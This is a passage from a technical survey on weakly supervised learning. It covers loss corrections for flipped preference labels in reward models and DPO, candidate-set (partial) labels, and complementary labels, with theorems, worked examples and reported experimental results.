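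Chiang and Sugiyama add a way to undo a matrix without inverting it, which they call the marginal chain. It uses conditional probabilities. Suppose B has a probability of 0.2 and C of 0.6 before we see the candidate set "B or C". If the set gives no information beyond ruling out the other answers, B now has a probability of ¼ and C of ¾, and we can weight their losses accordingly. No weight is negative, so the loss can't be either. But the weights depend on the true probabilities, which the learner is trying to find out.

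Is an inverse always necessary? Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, show that it isn't, if each item has a single true label that the right classifier can predict from its features. Their example has three true labels and two weak ones. Suppose people approve of a wrong answer with probability 10%, a partly right one with 50% and a right one with 90%:

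$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.5&0.9\\0.9&0.5&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no left inverse because the middle column is the average of the other two. An approval rate of 50% could mean that all the answers are partly right, or that half are right and half are wrong. But if answers with the same features are always equally good, the second explanation is ruled out, and the approval rate determines the label.

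They call the general condition separation. Let $\mathcal D_i(x)$ be the set of weak-label distributions that the learner considers possible for item $x$ if its true label is $i$. If we know $T$, each set contains a single distribution. The separation degree is the smallest KL divergence between a distribution in one label's set and a distribution in another's:

$$\gamma=\inf_{x,\;i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal D_i(x)\,\|\,\mathcal D_j(x)\big).$$

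The learner can recover the right classifier if the separation $\gamma$ is positive, as in the approval example, where it is about 0.37. If $\gamma$ is zero, learning can be arbitrarily hard. *Learning Structured Models with Weak Supervision* (Wang, 2024) describes separation as measuring both what the learner already knows and how informative the label is.

Separation adds a way to use partial knowledge of the transition matrix. For instance, if the true label is always more likely to be reported than any wrong one by at least some fixed margin, treating the noisy labels as correct still leads to the right classifier. The same reasoning extends an older condition for candidate sets, a limit on the ambiguity degree, to sets that sometimes omit the true label.

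Wang, Ning and Roth also give a case where knowing who is more reliable is enough. Two annotators label answers as right or wrong, each with an unknown error rate that is the same for every answer, and we know that the first is better by at least a certain margin. The first therefore says "right" more often than the second on right answers and less often on wrong ones. We can tell which answers are right by comparing these rates, even if the annotators are correct only 40% and 30% of the time. For a reward model, a known gap in competence between two groups of judges could therefore replace an answer key. But the gap has to hold on every answer, and the features must determine which answers are right. If a reward model can't distinguish a sound diagnosis from a plausible false one, a 50% approval rate is ambiguous again.

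### Comparisons that state the wrong order

Now suppose that people's intended choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a share $e$ of the comparisons, chosen at random, states the reverse order. There are two true orders and two stated ones, so

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-e&e\\e&1-e\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-2e}\begin{pmatrix}1-e&-e\\-e&1-e\end{pmatrix}.$$

Backward correction turns this inverse into a corrected loss:

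$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{stated order})-e\,\ell(\text{reverse order})}{1-2e}.$$

At $e=0.2$, the correction weights the stated order's loss by 4/3 and the reverse order's loss by −1/3. The correction is impossible at $e=0.5$, where the stated order gives no information about the intended one.

Without a correction, flipped labels shrink the reward differences a model learns. If 20% of comparisons are flipped, the observed preference probabilities are $0.2+0.6\,\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the true reward difference. An ordinary reward model that matches these probabilities learns a difference of 0.57 when the true difference is 1, and 1.22 when it is 3. However large the true difference, the learned one never exceeds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The ranking stays correct, so the error matters when the size of the differences affects the result, as it does with a KL penalty.

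*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, treating $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. The paper proves that the bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$ if the scores are linear in known features and the starting policy covers those features well. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

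The main test of robust DPO, which corrects for flipped labels, had a language model complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. When 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons were flipped, robust DPO achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. Ordinary DPO on the flipped data reached 0.88. When policies were instead trained on separate reward models, the average reward on flipped data was 0.78 without the correction and 0.94 with it, compared with 0.99 on clean data.

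Conservative DPO, an alternative, uses the same two losses but adds them, with weights $1-e$ and $e$. This is label smoothing, a common way to prevent overconfidence. It compresses the rewards a second time instead of restoring them. When 20% of the labels are flipped, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.34. In the review test, conservative DPO reached 0.83, less than uncorrected DPO.

A later comparison is less favourable to robust DPO. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons of answers to general prompts, with some of the labels flipped at random. A separate reward model then judged each policy's answers against those of a policy trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. A win rate of 50% means the two policies are equally good.

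| Win rate (%) | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Reliability weights | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Even with the exact flip rate, robust DPO recovered only part of the loss. The paper's own method, in the last row, gives each comparison a reliability weight and lowers it when the trained policy strongly contradicts the label. It did better than training on clean labels. Finding flipped labels can't fully explain this result, because the method won 52.8% of the time even when no labels were flipped. It also found only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of the labels it flagged as flipped were correct.

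Single comparisons contain too little information to do much better. Luo and colleagues show that if a comparison is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knows the true reward difference $d$ will sometimes misjudge whether it was flipped. The probability of this error is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ (here $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm), or 27% for a difference of 1. The error arises because an honest judge often prefers the slightly worse answer, which looks the same as a flip.

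Flip rates can also vary between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses forward correction and estimates a flip probability for each comparison from the answers' length, how predictable their text is, and their rewards. Forward correction gives much less influence than backward correction to comparisons whose labels look wrong. For example, if the model gives the stated order a probability of 5% and $e=0.2$, the comparison's influence on the next training step is 0.95 in ordinary DPO, 1.28 with backward correction and 0.12 with forward correction. Backward correction therefore gives the most influence to the labels that are most likely to be wrong, and relies on the other comparisons to cancel the mistakes on average. Luo and colleagues point out that Xu and colleagues' method is consistent only if its model of the flip probability is correct.

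Correcting for the wrong flip rate can make a bad reward worse. In the earlier example, 70% of labellers prefer the confident wrong answer. If we assume a flip rate of 20% for all comparisons, we infer that (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 = 83% really prefer it, and its reward advantage over the right answer grows from 0.85 to 1.61. The correction is meant to remove random slips, but here most labellers really do prefer the wrong answer.

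### Can the comparisons reveal the flip rate?

With two outputs, we see one probability and can't separate the reward difference from the flip rate $e$. Three outputs seem to solve this because they give three observed probabilities for three unknowns (two independent reward differences and $e$).

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, B's is 1 higher than C's, and 20% of comparisons are flipped. People then report preferring A to B 63.9% of the time, B to C 63.9%, and A to C 72.8%. If we assumed no flips, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 75.7% for A over C from the first two rates. The observed rate is lower because of the flips, and solving the three equations for the two reward gaps and the flip rate $e$ gives $e=0.2$.

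But the shortfall is evidence of flips only because we assumed the logistic function. If the link function is the cumulative normal distribution, the same three probabilities imply a flip rate of 22%. With the cumulative Cauchy distribution, which approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, they imply about 7%. And if the true link function is $0.2+0.6\,\sigma(d)$, which levels off at 20% and 80%, there may be no flips. Comparing more outputs or collecting more judgments can't exclude this possibility, because this function without flips gives every pair the same probability as the logistic function with 20% flips.

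We also cannot tell from the data whether the flip rate $e$ is below one half, because a flip rate of 20% with rewards $r$ produces the same choices as a flip rate of 80% with rewards $-r$. We have to assume that people state the right order more often than not. Reliability weights need a similar assumption, because they rely on the policy's first fit to identify which comparisons are wrong. Flips may depend on features of the answers, such as a confident tone. Luo and colleagues note that even a minority of such flips can point this first fit in the wrong direction.

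### Why a corrected risk can fall below zero

Backward correction has a cost even when the flip rate is known. The logistic loss of the reverse order equals the loss of the stated order plus the reward difference $d$ in favour of the stated order. We can therefore rewrite the corrected loss as

$$\tilde\ell=\ln(1+e^{-d})-\frac{e}{1-2e}\,d,$$

where the $e$ in the fraction is the flip rate and the one in the logarithm is the base of the natural logarithm. As $d$ grows, the first term goes to zero and the second to minus infinity. With many judgments of the same pair, some state the opposite order and limit $d$. But when each pair appears only once, as is typical, a network flexible enough to memorize every comparison can lower its training loss forever by making all the stated differences larger, including the flipped ones.

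The correction also makes the loss noisy. For a pair with $d=3$ in the intended order, the true loss is 0.05. With 20% flips, the corrected loss has the same average but a standard deviation of 2, and with 40% flips the standard deviation is 7.3. Even at 20% flips, estimating the average to within 0.01 takes tens of thousands of comparisons.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, studied this problem for data with some known positives and many unlabeled items. If $\pi$ is the class prior, the share of positives in the population, the unbiased estimate of the risk is

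$$\hat R(f)=\pi\hat R_P^{+}(f)+\big[\hat R_U^{-}(f)-\pi\hat R_P^{-}(f)\big].$$

Here $\hat R_P^{+}$ and $\hat R_P^{-}$ are the average losses on the known positives when we count them as positive and as negative, and $\hat R_U^{-}$ is the average loss on the unlabeled items when we count them as negative. The bracket estimates the negatives' contribution to the risk, and this estimate can fall below zero even though the true contribution can't. Suppose half the population is positive, and a network memorizes the known positives and calls everything else negative. Its estimated error is 0 + [0 − 0.5 × 1] = −50%, but its real error rate on new items is 50%, since it misses every positive.

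Their remedy is to replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative. Like taking absolute values, this gives a biased but consistent estimate. In one experiment, a network learned to separate even from odd digits using 100 known positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the unbiased estimate, the training risk fell below zero and the error on new images rose. With the non-negative estimate, the error didn't rise, and it ended lower than that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 labeled negatives. The unbiased estimate also led to overfitting on all four larger benchmarks, and the non-negative estimate prevented it.

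Setting negative values to zero removes any gain from going below zero, but the memorizing network still scores zero, the same as a perfect classifier. The training algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues therefore also takes a backward step whenever the bracket becomes negative on a small batch of data. Yoshida and colleagues object that these fixes make the loss improper, so its minimum may no longer be at the true probabilities. They propose a penalty that gives any proper weak-label loss a lower limit and keeps it proper.

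In a 2020 study of complementary labels, Chou and colleagues argued that unbiased risk estimates mislead training for a related reason. The gradient sets the direction of each training step. An unbiased estimate gives the right direction on average, but individual steps can vary so much that most point far from it. Chou and colleagues accepted some bias in exchange for steadier steps, and their classifiers overfitted less. Yoshida and colleagues note that the losses used by Chou and colleagues have a lower limit but may not be proper.

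*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one objective for several kinds of weak label and avoids negative risks from the start. If 80% of the answers in a group are right, a perfect classifier marks exactly 20% of them as wrong. The objective adds up how far the classifier's share is from the known share in each group, so it can't be negative. This requires that the shares are known and that a perfect classifier is possible. One group is not enough, because a classifier that marks any 20% of the answers as wrong also reaches zero. If a second group has 30% right answers, the shares in the two groups form an invertible matrix, and only the perfect classifier matches both, provided that the right answers in both groups are of the same kind and so are the wrong ones.

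## What can be learned when people can only narrow the answer to a set?

To correct a loss for weak labels, we need to know how often each true label leads to each weak label, but with candidate sets we can sometimes do without these numbers. If a reviewer of our medical question answers "B or C", and one of the two is right, then a model that answers A or D is wrong, regardless of how the reviewer tends to choose sets. If C is right, a model that answers B is also wrong, but we can't tell from this set. To detect that mistake, we need other sets, for the same question or similar ones.

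### How often a mistake shows

Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, work out when enough of these mistakes come to light. They count a set error whenever a model's answer lies outside the candidate set, and they study the method that picks the model with the fewest set errors. Since the set always contains the true label, every set error is a real error. But a real error causes no set error if the wrong answer happens to be in the set. The ambiguity degree, which Cour, Sapp and Taskar introduced in 2011, limits how often this can happen. It is the highest probability with which some wrong label accompanies the true one:

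$$\gamma=\sup_{(x,y),\;y'\neq y}\Pr(y'\in S\mid x,y),$$

where $S$ is the candidate set and the supremum covers every item $x$ and true label $y$ that can occur. A wrong answer to any item therefore lies outside the set with probability at least $1-\gamma$, so the rate of set errors is at least $1-\gamma$ times the rate of real errors. If $\gamma$ is below 1, a model that never makes set errors never makes real ones either.

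Suppose C is right and B joins it in 90% of sets, more often than any other wrong answer does. A model that answers B contradicts the set one time in ten. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 for all questions, a model that gets 5% of them wrong contradicts at least 0.5% of the sets. Its chance of agreeing with all of 1,000 independent sets is at most $0.995^{1000}$, or 0.7%. About 100 exact labels would rule it out just as reliably. If B joins C in every set, a model that answers B never contradicts any of them. Liu and Dietterich prove that the method then fails however much data it has, provided that the class of models includes one that makes this mistake and never contradicts a set.

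Exposing one bad model isn't enough, because in a large class of models some bad one may agree with all the sets by luck. Let $d$ be the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different labelings the class can produce, let $L$ be the number of labels, and let $\theta=\ln\frac{2}{1+\gamma}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model's error rate is below $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples exceeds

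$$n_0=\frac{4}{\theta\varepsilon}\left[d\left(\ln 4d+2\ln L+\ln\frac{1}{\theta\varepsilon}\right)+\ln\frac1\delta+1\right].$$

For $d=10$, four labels, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this is about 12,000 examples with exact labels and 200,000 at $\gamma=0.9$. The number of examples goes to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that each item has a single true label, that the candidate set always contains it, and that some model in the class labels every item correctly. Liu and Dietterich leave open what happens when the set can omit the true label or no model in the class is perfect.

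The ambiguity degree is a maximum over individual items, not an average over the data. If reviewers always find B plausible on nine questions out of ten and never on the tenth, B joins C in 90% of sets but $\gamma$ is 1. Learning may still succeed if the model applies what it learns from the tenth question to the other nine. Liu and Dietterich cover such cases with a weaker condition. Every imperfect model in the class must have a set error rate that is at least some fixed fraction of its real error rate. This condition fails if the network is flexible enough to treat the tenth question differently from the other nine.

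### Why an invertible matrix is a different condition

Yoshida and colleagues prove that an ambiguity degree below 1 guarantees that the transition matrix has a left inverse when there are two or three labels, but not when there are four. In their four-label counterexample, each set contains the right answer and one wrong answer, chosen with equal probability from two possibilities.

| Right answer | "A or C" | "A or D" | "B or C" | "B or D" |
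|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| D | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

No wrong answer accompanies the right one more than half the time, so $\gamma=0.5$. But all four sets are equally common if A and B are each right in half of the cases, and also if C and D are. These two mixtures produce the same distribution of sets, so the matrix has no left inverse. If the features of a case determine its answer, there is no mixture to recover. For example, when A is right, only A appears in every set.

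Conversely, the matrix can have an inverse even when $\gamma=1$. Suppose a reviewer approves 40% of the right answers and gives no verdict on any other answer, which amounts to giving the candidate set "right or wrong". A wrong answer's set then always includes the label "right", so $\gamma=1$, and a model that labels every answer right makes no set errors. But the inverse still lets us recover the share of right answers. If the reviewer approves 20% of the answers of some kind, half of all answers of that kind are right. This calculation requires knowing the 40% approval rate, whereas Liu and Dietterich's method does not.

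Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018), in *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models*, allow both unknown proportions and items whose features don't settle the label. They treat all the items with the same candidate set as a mixture of classes and ask when the classes can be recovered. No two labels may appear in exactly the same sets, since swapping their names would then leave the data unchanged. Recovery also requires enough different mixtures, and classes that are distinct in a certain sense. The classes are distinct enough if, for instance, each has some items that could belong to no other class. For our question, this would mean that B is unmistakably right in some cases and C in others.

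### When the set gives no hint about its members

Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, call candidate sets proper if the probability of a set is the same whichever of its members is right. It may differ from question to question. A proper set rules out the other answers and does nothing else, so the chances of its members keep their old proportions. This gives an unbiased estimate of the risk, which weights the loss for each member by its share of the set's total probability:

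$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j\in S}\frac{p(j|x)}{\sum_{k\in S}p(k|x)}\,\ell(f(x),j)\right].$$

With the earlier probabilities of 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, the weights for a proper set "B or C" are ¼ for B and ¾ for C. But if the reviewer answers "B or C" in 60% of the cases where C is right and only 20% of the cases where B is right, C is 90% likely given that answer, and an estimate that uses the ¼ and ¾ weights is biased.

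Wu and colleagues replace the unknown probabilities $p(j|x)$ with the model's own predictions, starting with equal weights and updating them during training. Lv, Xu and colleagues had already derived the same procedure differently in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020). They wanted to count only the smallest loss in each set, because they expected the model to fit the true label most easily. But a wrong early choice would persist to the end of training, so they shift the weights gradually instead. If a set contains only B and C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, their weights become 3/7 and 4/7. Training on similar items whose sets leave out B then shifts the weights further towards C. Lv and colleagues proved consistency only for items whose features determine the label, whereas the estimate of Wu and colleagues also allows items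 with the same features to have different labels.

Proper sets can still leave out information needed to learn the right answer. A reviewer who always recognises when A or D is right, but can never tell B from C, gives the sets "A", "D" and "B or C". These sets are proper, yet every way of dividing the probability between B and C fits them equally well. The unbiased estimate exists in theory, but the weights it needs can't be learned from any amount of such data.

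### Letting chance choose the set

A developer can also choose the sets. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), a computer draws a set of $m$ labels at random, and a person says whether the true label is in it. With four labels and $m = 2$, "yes" leaves the two labels in the set as candidates, and "no" leaves the other two. If the replies are truthful, the candidate sets are proper, and each wrong label appears alongside the true one a third of the time.

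Su and colleagues prove that the risk is

$$R(f)=m\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\ell\mid\text{yes}]-(m-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar\ell\mid\text{no}],$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the labels in the set. For pairs of answers, a system's accuracy is the share of its answers inside the set when the reply is "yes", minus half that share when the reply is "no". If the system is right 70% of the time, these shares are 80% and 20%, and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

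The subtraction can again make the estimated risk negative. In a test on photographs of house numbers, with sets of seven out of ten digits, the uncorrected estimate gave 40% accuracy, and an absolute-value correction raised this to 89%. Converting the replies into ordinary candidate sets and applying the procedure of Lv and colleagues gave 93%. A computer generated all the replies from the true labels, so every reply was truthful.

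People who can't solve the problem don't know the true reply to every question. Four of the six pairs of answers include only one of B and C, so a reviewer who can't tell B from C knows the reply only for "B or C?" and "A or D?". If we let the reviewer skip the other four questions, B appears in every remaining set that contains C, and $\gamma$ returns to 1. If we require replies to those four questions, the reviewer has to guess.

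### One label for several items

Sometimes people can judge items only as a group. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies labels that are a fixed function of the true labels of $M$ items, such as the sum of two handwritten digits. The ambiguity degree does not help here, because a sum of 2 always leaves the same possibilities: 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0.

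They propose a different test, which requires that if all $M$ items in a group have the same true label, changing all of them to another label changes the group's label. Sums pass this test. A judge who reports only whether two answers differ in correctness fails it, because two right answers and two wrong ones lead to the same report. A model that mistakes every right answer for wrong and every wrong one for right would fit these reports perfectly. The condition is necessary for learning to work under every distribution of items, since the data might consist of one item repeated. It is also sufficient if the items are drawn independently from one distribution and the class of models contains the correct one.

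Suppose a reviewer can tell only whether a four-step solution is right as a whole. This feedback meets the test, since four right steps and four wrong ones get different verdicts. But the sample size in the guarantee grows like $c^{2M-2}/\varepsilon^M$, where $c$ is the number of possible labels for each item and $M$ is the number of items. With $c=2$, $M=4$ and an error rate of 5% per step, this factor alone is about 10 million. It shrinks to $1/\varepsilon=20$ if at least one item's label always affects the result, as every digit affects a sum. No step has that property here, because once one step is wrong, a second mistake doesn't change the verdict. The steps of a solution are also hardly independent of each other.

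### How researchers tune and compare the methods

The sample bounds explain little about the methods used in practice. Seo and Huh (2020), in *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning*, trained networks with one of the simplest losses, the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to the set. If the set is {B, C} and the network gives B 0.3 and C 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Across four real datasets, this loss had the best average rank of twelve methods. The networks had about 100,000 parameters and about 10,000 training examples, and for such flexible models, bounds like Liu and Dietterich's are too loose to guarantee anything. If the weighting procedure recomputes its weights before every training step and uses the logarithmic loss, it changes the network in the same direction as the simple loss does.

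*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 algorithms on 11 real datasets. No algorithm was best on every dataset, and many simple ones matched or beat elaborate ones. The paper also found that two earlier papers had ranked the same algorithms differently on the same data with identical networks. Many algorithms that need little tuning would have gained more from training on the correct labels that researchers usually reserve for tuning.

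One substitute for correct labels is the covering rate, the share of held-out items for which the model's answer is in the candidate set. It ranks models correctly if all wrong labels are equally likely to enter a set, but the ranking can be badly wrong when some mistakes are persuasive. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are so absurd that no reviewer includes them. A second model is right 70% of the time, and reviewers include its mistakes in 90% of sets. The covering rate is 80% for the first model and 97% for the second, so it ranks the less accurate model higher.

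The benchmark also includes sets that people made. Ten crowd workers looked at each of 50,000 small pictures and marked whichever of ten labels might apply. They marked 1.4 labels on average, and sets from only a few workers often missed the true label. Merging the sets of all ten workers reduces the misses but makes the sets more ambiguous. If each worker independently includes a certain wrong label half the time, the merged set includes it 99.9% of the time.

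### Marking the outputs that "could be the best"

Suppose a reviewer sees several outputs for a prompt and marks every one that could be the best. A reward model could learn from this candidate set. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several outputs gives output $j$, with reward $r_j$, a probability of $e^{r_j}/\sum_k e^{r_k}$ of being the best, and training would maximize the total probability of the marked outputs. With two outputs, marking one is an ordinary preference comparison, and marking both leaves the reward model unchanged.

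Allowing people to mark both answers can correct an error that most of them share. In the earlier example, 70% of labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Suppose these labellers mark both answers, while the other 30% mark only the right one. The right answer is then in every set and the wrong one in 70% of them, so the reward model learns to prefer the right answer. This still works if some of the majority mark only the wrong answer, as long as more than four sevenths of them mark both. Even one expert in twenty reviewers could be enough, provided the other nineteen always include the right answer and any reviewer may get any question. It is uncertain whether people hedge this much. The crowd workers seldom did, although most of their pictures were presumably easy.

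This advantage can disappear when the best answer varies among cases with the same features. Suppose that C is best in 60% of such cases and A in 40%. When C is best, reviewers add A as a precaution 90% of the time, and when A is best they mark only A. A is then in 94% of the sets and C in 60%, so the model with the fewest set errors chooses A, the less likely answer, even though $\gamma$ is only 0.9. The sets also aren't proper, so the weighted loss is biased. Inverting the transition matrix would give the right shares, but only if we knew how often reviewers add A as a precaution.

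When two outputs are equally good and reviewers always mark both, the model can choose either. If reviewers instead pick one of the two at random, no output is in every set, and Liu and Dietterich's theorem no longer applies. A more serious problem arises when a wrong answer is so persuasive that reviewers always mark it along with the right one. The data are then the same as if both answers were right, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't separate them.

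Even when the sets reveal the best output, they may not show how much better it is than the others, which also matters when a policy is trained with a KL penalty.

### Language models trained on candidate sets

Candidate sets can help with labelling text. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a large language model to list every label that might fit a text, then trained a small language model on the lists with weights like those of Lv and colleagues. On three datasets, GPT-3.5's lists contained the true label 14 to 27 percentage points more often than its single answers did. In sorting questions into six types, the small model reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the strongest method based on single labels and 97.8% for training on correct labels. On five other tasks, its gain over the single-label method was 0.1 to 2.3 points. *Calibrating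 Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes a similar method that draws one label from each list in every round of training, favouring labels the model has already predicted. Both methods train classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so they offer little direct evidence about reward models, which must score new outputs for every prompt.

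Xia and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with fixed features and unlimited data, that learning from a teacher's two most likely labels tolerates more noise than learning from its single best guess. It only requires the true label to be more common than any single wrong label in the teacher's training data. Even this condition fails when 70% of people prefer a confident wrong answer.

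## What can be learned when people can only say which answers are wrong?

If a reviewer of our medical question can only say "it is not A", the candidate set is B, C and D. A complementary label is a candidate set that leaves out one option, so Liu and Dietterich's theorem covers it. The model that contradicts the fewest rejections becomes accurate as data grow if reviewers never reject a right answer, they reject every wrong answer with at least some minimum probability, and the theorem's other conditions hold. Reviewers don't have to reject all wrong answers equally often.

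Here too, a few experts can outweigh a majority that finds B persuasive. Suppose C is right, 5% of reviewers reject B, and the rest reject A or D. Then C is the only answer that nobody rejects. But if another 10% of reviewers reject C because they have never heard of it, B has the fewest rejections and the model learns the wrong answer.

Measuring a system's accuracy, or learning from cases whose features don't settle the answer, takes a stronger assumption about which wrong answer reviewers reject.

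### The loss for a random rejection

The simplest assumption is that the rejection is equally likely to fall on any of the $K-1$ wrong options. For this case, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, derive an unbiased loss. If the reviewer rejects option $k$, it is the sum of the losses for all options minus $K-1$ times the loss for the rejected one:

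$$\bar\ell(f(x),k)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(f(x),j)-(K-1)\,\ell(f(x),k).$$

To see why it works, let $y$ be the right answer and average over the possible rejections. Each has probability $1/(K-1)$, which cancels the factor $K-1$:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\bar\ell(f(x),k)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(f(x),j)-\sum_{k\neq y}\ell(f(x),k)=\ell(f(x),y).$$

This is backward correction again, with a transition matrix that has zeros on the diagonal and $1/(K-1)$ everywhere else. For our question $K=4$, and a model might give the following probabilities:

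| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary loss if this answer is right | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Corrected loss if a reviewer rejects this answer | −0.18 | 1.90 | 5.19 | −0.18 |

If C is right, reviewers reject A, B and D equally often, and the corrected loss averages (−0.18 + 1.90 − 0.18)/3 = 0.51, the same as the ordinary loss for C. Because the corrected loss includes a subtraction, a flexible network can again push the training risk below zero.

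The formula that Ishida and colleagues published in 2017 worked only for certain symmetric losses, not for the logarithmic loss that most networks use. The 2019 version works for any loss, including the error rate, so developers can also choose a model's settings using rejections instead of correct labels.

Reviewers may be able to reject several answers at once. For a set $\bar Y$ of $s$ rejected options, *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* gives the loss

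$$\sum_{j\notin\bar Y}\ell(f(x),j)-\frac{K-1-s}{s}\sum_{k\in\bar Y}\ell(f(x),k).$$

When $s=1$, this reduces to the formula above, and when $s=K-1$, it reduces to the loss for the one remaining answer. It requires every set of $s$ wrong answers to be equally likely, so it doesn't fit a reviewer who rejects whatever looks wrong.

### Two options, and two hundred

With two options, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss for the option that the reviewer didn't reject. Saying that one of two outputs is not the better one is the same as saying that the other is. The theory of complementary labels therefore adds nothing to pairwise comparisons and becomes useful only from three options up. (Saying that one of two outputs is *wrong* is different, because the other may be wrong too. The formula assumes that exactly one option is right.)

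Each random rejection becomes less informative as the number of options grows. If four answers are equally likely, ruling one out gives 0.42 bits of information, while learning the right answer gives 2 bits. With 100 options, the figures are 0.014 and 6.6 bits. Ishida and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training examples, but grow at least in proportion to $K-1$ for $K$ options. In their tests on handwritten digits, a linear classifier trained on random rejections was right about 95% of the time with three digits and 57% with all ten, though ten digits are also harder to tell apart.

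Training on random rejections almost fails when photographs show 100 or 200 kinds of object. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 5.5% with 100 kinds and 4.0% with 200. Making the rejections deliberately uneven raises these to 46.7% and 32.2%. The method groups similar pictures with a pretrained network and assigns each group four labels at random. For each picture, an AI model that can read images then picks one of the four labels that doesn't fit.

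Uneven rejections can help because the rejected answer can indicate which answer is right. If a reviewer always rejects A when B is right, B when C is right, C when D is right and D when A is right, anyone who knows this pattern can work out the right answer from each rejection. In the experiment, much of the information probably comes from the grouping, since the rejected label is a clue to which four labels were on offer, and thus to the picture's group. Learning the pattern also takes correct labels. Mai and colleagues used five correctly labelled pictures per class to estimate the transition matrix. A developer can't learn the pattern this way when nobody knows the right answers.

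### When reviewers choose what to reject

When people choose which answer to reject, they don't choose at random. In *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out that someone labelling a handwritten 3 is more likely to say "not 1" than "not 8", because 8 looks more like 3. They allow a different probability for each pair of right and rejected answers, and prove that forward correction leads to the best classifier if the transition matrix of these probabilities is invertible.

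*Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates* (2022) notes that the matrix may not be invertible. For instance, A and B might be heart conditions and C and D infections. If reviewers recognise only the general kind of illness, they reject one of the infections at random when the patient has a heart condition, and one of the heart conditions at random when the patient has an infection. The rejections then follow the same pattern whether A or B is right, so even unlimited data would reveal only whether the patient has a heart condition or an infection.

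Yu and colleagues estimate the matrix using a few items per class, for example ten, whose right answer is obvious. The answers people reject on similar items show how often each wrong answer gets rejected when that class is right. This assumes people reject answers in the same way on hard items as on obvious ones. A doctor who recognises an obvious case of C might reject any of the other three answers, but on a hard case of C she may be unable to rule out B. The matrix estimated from obvious cases would then be wrong for the hard ones, where the developer needs help.

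In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested these assumptions on rejections collected from crowd workers. Each worker saw a picture with four randomly drawn labels and chose one that didn't fit. With ten classes, 3.9% of the choices rejected the true label, more than a third of the 10% expected from blind choice. The workers also favored certain rejections, such as animal labels for pictures of vehicles. Forward correction that assumed uniform rejections reached 64% accuracy on artificial uniform labels and 35% on the workers' labels. Using the workers' actual average rejection rates raised the second figure only to 38%.

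Wang and colleagues identify wrong rejections as the main cause of the drop. Even a few matter because the uniform correction multiplies their effect. Suppose a system is right on 70% of ten-option questions, and 4% of the labels reject the right answer while the rest reject a wrong answer chosen uniformly at random. The system's answer then matches the rejected one in 0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 30%/9 = 6% of cases. The correction multiplies this share by nine to get an error rate of 54%, which puts the system's accuracy at 46%.

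### Rejections that arise class by class

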